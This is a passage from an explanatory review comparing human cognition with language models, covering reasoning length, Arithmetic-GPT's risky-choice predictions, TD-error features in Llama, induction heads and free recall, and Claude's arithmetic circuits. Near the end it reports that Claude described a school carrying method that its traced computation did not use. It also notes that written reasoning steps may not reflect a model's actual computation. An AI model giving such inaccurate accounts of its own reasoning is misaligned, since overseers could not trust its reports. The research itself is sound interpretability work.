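The two studies' arithmetic findings are compatible, because a model can write slightly more for two-digit sums even if the difference is smaller than it is for people. Neither study shows whether the written working causes the correct answers. The effort settings in Hu and Wang's study barely changed how much the models wrote, so the unchanged correlations with human response times are weak evidence that the match would hold if effort changed substantially.

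### When people and models stop

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, used de Varda's data to compare different attempts at the same problem, which removes the effect of some problems being harder than others. Across the grid puzzles, models again wrote more on those that took people longer, although the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. But among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about a quarter longer than their failed ones, while models' failed attempts were about a quarter longer than their successful ones.

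Some people apparently gave up early, while others kept trying without success. Among people's failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. Models' failed attempts contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait", than successful attempts of the same length.

Wang explains the difference with a rule for when further thought is worthwhile:

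expected improvement from one more step − cost of that step > 0

A person who sees no promising next step may stop because continuing takes time and effort. A model may continue because its training made another step seem useful, or rewarded long answers whether or not they were correct. People and models could therefore use similar steps but stop at different points, so the result is better evidence that they differ in persistence than that they differ in how they solve the puzzles.

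The evidence for that difference also has gaps. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang compared attempts by different models, not repeated attempts by the same model. The models solved few of the grid puzzles, and QwQ-32B solved only 20 of 400. A second task, intuitive reasoning, gave results in the same direction, but on relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer in both groups when Wang analysed the two groups separately. Wang proposes randomly varying the token limit for the same model and having it attempt each problem repeatedly, to find out when more working improves the answer.

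Another approach is to test models on tasks where deliberation makes people perform worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024) found that written reasoning lowered models' performance on three kinds of these tasks, including visual recognition, but not on some others. Whether models show the same effect as people therefore depends on whether they share the human limitation that causes it.

A model may not follow the steps it writes, so even a close match between its written steps and a person's would leave some doubt about whether the two carry out the task in the same way. De Varda told MIT News that the written steps often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is correct. He thinks the actual computation probably takes place in an abstract form inside the model, not in the words.

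## Evidence that some computations are shared

A model's written steps may differ from the computation behind its answer, so some researchers look for other kinds of evidence. Some control everything a model learns from, so that it has no human answers to copy. Others examine a model's internal activity during a task, then alter that activity to see whether the model's behavior changes.

### A network trained only on sums

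*Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) describes Arithmetic-GPT, a language model with about 10 million parameters, compared with Centaur's 70 billion. Its training data consisted of a million computer-generated equations, such as 30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93, and contained no words or human choices.

Sums like these give a gamble's expected value, which is its average payout. One gamble in the paper offers a 10% chance of winning $10 and a 90% chance of losing $12. Another offers a 60% chance of winning $22 and a 40% chance of losing $13.

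First gamble: 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 12 = 1.0 − 10.8 = −9.8

Second gamble: 0.6 × 22 − 0.4 × 13 = 13.2 − 5.2 = 8.0

The second gamble is better by $17.80 on average. Valuing a delayed reward takes similar arithmetic. If a reward loses 15% of its value for each year of delay, $100 in a year is worth 0.85 × $100 = $85 now.

In one set of equations, the frequencies of the numbers matched those in everyday life. Probabilities near 0 and 1 were more common than those near 0.5, as in the English phrases people use for likelihood. Small amounts were more common than large ones, as in payments from British bank accounts. In a second set, every number was equally likely.

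The researchers gave Arithmetic-GPT the sums for each gamble and for the difference between them, and recorded its internal activity. They then fitted a regression that used this activity to predict how many people chose each gamble. The network itself never chose between gambles, and human choices affected only the regression. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method explained on problems it was not fitted to.

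| Method | Gambles | Delayed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, everyday frequencies | 57.7% | 83.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, equal frequencies | 56.4% | 81.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, everyday frequencies but random signs on the answers | 38.5% | 68.3% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, no training | 33.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, problems in words | 54.0% | 89.9% |
| Network trained directly on human choices | 62.3% | 84.9% |

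Even the untrained network, with random parameters, explained a third of the variation in the gambles, so the regression can extract a good deal from almost any encoding of the numbers. Training on correct sums raised the share explained to more than half, while training on sums with random signs raised it only a little.

Prospect theory explained 51.5% of the variation in choices on the same gambles. On a smaller set of gambles it explained 54.2%, slightly more than Arithmetic-GPT's 51.7%. Testing the theory on the same choices it was fitted to gave it an advantage, but the regression had the advantage of hundreds of adjustable weights, compared with only a few for the theory.

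Training on everyday frequencies hardly improved the network's predictions, but it had a clearer effect on how the network represented numbers. Zhu and colleagues fitted prospect theory's curve to the network's representation of probabilities. On the fitted curve, a 10% chance has the weight of about a 19% chance, as it does on the classic curve for people choosing between gains. Networks trained on other frequencies showed fewer human-like distortions. The match was weaker for losses, which counted 1.4 times as much as gains in the network and about 2.25 times as much in people.

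Neither contamination nor imitation can explain these distortions, because the network was not trained on human writing. The distortions are more consistent with people and the network having reached similar solutions. The numbers that each processes occur with similar frequencies, and both distinguish less sharply between intermediate probabilities than between those near 0 or 1. Zhu and colleagues do not claim a shared mechanism. They write that language models do not directly model human cognitive processes and are better suited to studying the problems that human cognition has to solve. Their experiment shows only that human-like biases can arise without human text. GPT-3 was trained on a lot of human text that it could imitate, so its biases may have a different origin.

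### Why altering a feature is better evidence than finding it

Llama's results in the same study illustrate a limit of this method. When Llama read the gambles in words and picked one, its choices explained only 14.2% of the variation in people's choices, while a regression on its internal activity explained 54%. The activity contained information that predicts people's choices well, but Llama's own choices did not reflect it.

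Centaur's brain-imaging result has the same weakness, since it also comes from a regression on internal activity. Like Da Pelo and colleagues, Orr and colleagues object that the result reflects only the task the brain and Centaur share. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), a review of AI models in brain science, concludes that predictive agreement alone cannot establish a mechanism.

Researchers can test whether a pattern of internal activity helps produce a model's answer, or is only a by-product, by changing the pattern and observing the model's behaviour. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have just remembered the answer, but the researchers found activity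 that represented Texas. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model used the Texas activity to reach its answer, because replacing a by-product should have made no difference.

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) obtained both possible outcomes in a single study, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*. English speakers can say "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her", and verbs differ in which form they usually take. People and language models tend to repeat a form they have just encountered, especially if it was unusual for the verb. The researchers recorded activity from Llama models reading such sentences and added it to the models' activity on new ones. When they reversed the part of the recorded activity that represented the verb's usual form, its effect on how strongly the models repeated the earlier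 form also reversed.

The recorded activity also contained an error signal, which measured how much the earlier sentence had differed from expectation. Some theories of human speech use such a signal to explain why people are more likely to repeat unusual forms. But the signal in the added activity did not influence the models' later sentences. Researchers who had looked only for correlations might have concluded that the models were using the human mechanism. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports a similar gap in a Qwen model, whose internal features predicted departures from a stated cultural norm far better than they controlled them.

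### Prediction errors inside Llama

Temporal difference (TD) learning extends the Rescorla–Wagner rule to rewards that come several steps later. The learner keeps a value Q for each action in each situation, and after every step calculates an error:

δ = r + γ × (value of the best next action) − Q

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to future rewards. The learner then adds a fraction α of the error δ to Q. Suppose going left has a value of 2. It gives no immediate reward but leads to a place where the best action has a value of 5. If γ is 0.9, δ is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and if α is 0.2, the value of going left rises from 2 to 2.5. Neuroscientists have linked such errors to the brain chemical dopamine in several species, which is evidence beyond behaviour that brains compute something similar.

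Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for these errors in Llama 3 70B. The team included Binz and Schulz, who also worked on Centaur. Llama played a simplified two-step task, going left or right to reach one of two places, then left or right again for a reward. Each choice always had the same result. Over 30 rounds, Llama often found the best route, and TD learning described its choices better than a rule that considered only immediate rewards. A rule that repeated earlier choices predicted Llama's choices less well than guessing.

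Llama represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers at each of its 80 layers, and a single number may contribute to many concepts. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer. This small network rebuilds each list by adding together patterns called features. Its training penalises inaccurate copies and the total activity of the features, so only a few features are active at a time. The researchers then compared every feature's activity with the TD errors of a learning model fitted to Llama's choices.

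The best match was a feature in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58. Its activation jumped when Llama received an unexpected reward or reached an unexpected place. Switching it off made Llama play worse and less like a TD learner. Switching off the layer-34 feature least related to TD errors did not reduce this resemblance to a TD learner. Forcing the best-matching feature to a strongly negative value made activity in later layers track the TD errors and action values less closely.

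Two further tasks gave similar results. In one, Llama predicted the moves of a TD-learning program in a five-by-five grid. Switching off four TD features made its predictions much worse, while switching off control features had very little effect. In the other, Llama read a random walk through a network of points and predicted the next point. This task had no rewards, but TD learning can also track which points tend to follow each other. Switching off one TD feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

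This is much better evidence of a shared computation than a match in choices, because Demircan and colleagues predicted an internal quantity from a theory, found it and showed that Llama's behaviour depended on it. But a correlation of 0.58 means the feature and the TD error share only about a third of their variation. The control features may also have been unimportant for any task, so a stricter test would switch off an equally active feature unrelated to TD errors. The researchers studied only one model in detail and do not know how it computes the errors.

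Da Pelo and colleagues did not count Centaur as learning during a task because its weights stay fixed. The Llama model that Demircan and colleagues studied also had fixed weights, yet its activity contained values that changed as it received rewards. Centaur is built on a closely related model, so it may do the same, although Demircan and colleagues did not test it.

Even if language models share TD errors with people, much of how people play would remain unexplained. In the original two-step task, for example, people also plan ahead. Programs that learn to play video games also use TD errors, but this doesn't show that they play as people do.

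### Attention heads and human recall

In a free-recall experiment, people study a list of words and then repeat them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was close to it in the list, more often one that came after it than one that came before. Psychologists explain this with the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model. It assumes that each word becomes linked to a slowly changing mental context:

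new context = ρ × old context + β × context of the current word

If β is 0.7, ρ is about 0.71, which keeps the strength of the context constant. A word then contributes 0.7 to the context when it appears, 0.5 one word later and 0.36 two words later. Neighbouring words therefore share much of their context, so recalling one helps the model recall the others. The words that came after the recalled word benefit more, because only their contexts contain a trace of it. If β is 1, each word replaces the old context completely, and the model recalls the list strictly in order.

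Language models contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of these, called induction heads, help the model continue a repeated sequence. If the text contained "cat table" earlier and "cat" appears again, an induction head retrieves information from "table" and makes it more likely as the next word.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) showed that CMR's equations have nearly the same structure as one kind of induction head. One step finds the context in which the current word appeared before, and another finds the word that goes with that context. The researchers then measured how strongly heads in 12 models attended to words at different distances from the current word's earlier occurrence. Heads attended most to words near that occurrence, and more to words after it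 than before it.

The researchers fitted CMR to these attention scores and compared it with a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average squared error was 0.11 for CMR and 1.0 for the bell curve. The fitted values of β were also in the range found in people. But the bell curve is a weak baseline. A good fit also shows only that a head's attention has the shape CMR predicts, not how the head produces that shape.

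Ji-An and colleagues also removed the 10% of heads that most resembled CMR. In most models, this reduced the model's ability to use earlier text more than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did. They caution that some other property of these heads could be responsible, and that the remaining heads can compensate for the missing ones. They also note that CMR updates its context word by word, while the known types of induction head use markers for each word's position.

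The models' output looks much less human than their attention scores. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave models 500 common words in random order and then repeated one from the middle. After people recall a word from a list, their chance of recalling another falls gradually with its distance from that word, in both directions. Most of the models strongly favoured the word that had followed the repeated one and treated nearly all the others alike, though Llama favoured it only slightly. The output may differ from the scores partly because models convert the scores into weights with an exponential function, so a score of 8 gets about 20 times the weight of a score of 5.

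The induction heads helped to cause this preference. In Qwen's assistant model, the next word's probability was 0.42% after removing the strongest induction head and 0.02% after removing 100. Removing random heads often raised that probability. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found that removing induction heads weakened the preference more than removing random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025), removing about 5% of the heads eliminated the preference for neighbouring words.

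Bajaj and colleagues also had Llama and Qwen copy lists of 14 letters, and removing induction heads impaired copying more than removing random heads did. Although induction heads resemble a theory of human memory, they may also have let Centaur repeat lists of digits far longer than people can remember, which is one of its least humanlike behaviors.

### Tracing a bias to its source

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to cognitive biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts a later estimate towards itself. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) traced the effect inside several models and found that connections between components explained it better than individual "biased" components did. The relevant connections differed between model families and between models with and without instruction training. If different mechanisms can produce the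 same bias in models, we cannot conclude from the bias alone that any of them uses the human mechanism.

*CogBias* (2026) tests whether biases correspond to particular directions in a model's activity, then alters the activity to reduce them. Success would show how the model represents a bias, but showing that people represent it similarly would require comparing the model with a tested theory of the human bias, as Demircan and colleagues did with TD learning.

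Interventions can also give different results in different contexts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an intervention that normally made a model more likely to answer "yes" to factual questions. On questions about chakras, it had opposite effects in an empty context and after a full conversation. An intervention is therefore good evidence about a feature's role in the situations tested, but the feature may have a different role in others.

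### Two routes to 95

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They approximated the model with a more readable version built from features, traced how the features influenced each other, and tested some of the links in the original model. They found two parallel routes that together gave 95. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" led to "ends in 5".

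When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. Neither of the two routes they had found worked this way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations written by people, but had to find its own way to do the arithmetic. Different processes could therefore produce the answer and the human-like explanation.

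The last-digit feature was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic. In a list of scientific references, Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helped Claude predict it. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9.

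Like many people, Claude knows the sums of one-digit numbers by heart, but the rest of the process determines how each uses this knowledge. Someone using the school method who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. Claude's two routes could also produce 85 if the estimate were too low, or 105 if it were too high. Claude could make the same kinds of error on 31 + 52, where there is nothing to carry. An experimenter who knew only that both sometimes answered 85 might infer a shared mechanism, and would need to see the other errors to tell the methods apart.

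Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The two routes may therefore be only part of how Claude adds, and the finding does not show how newer models add.
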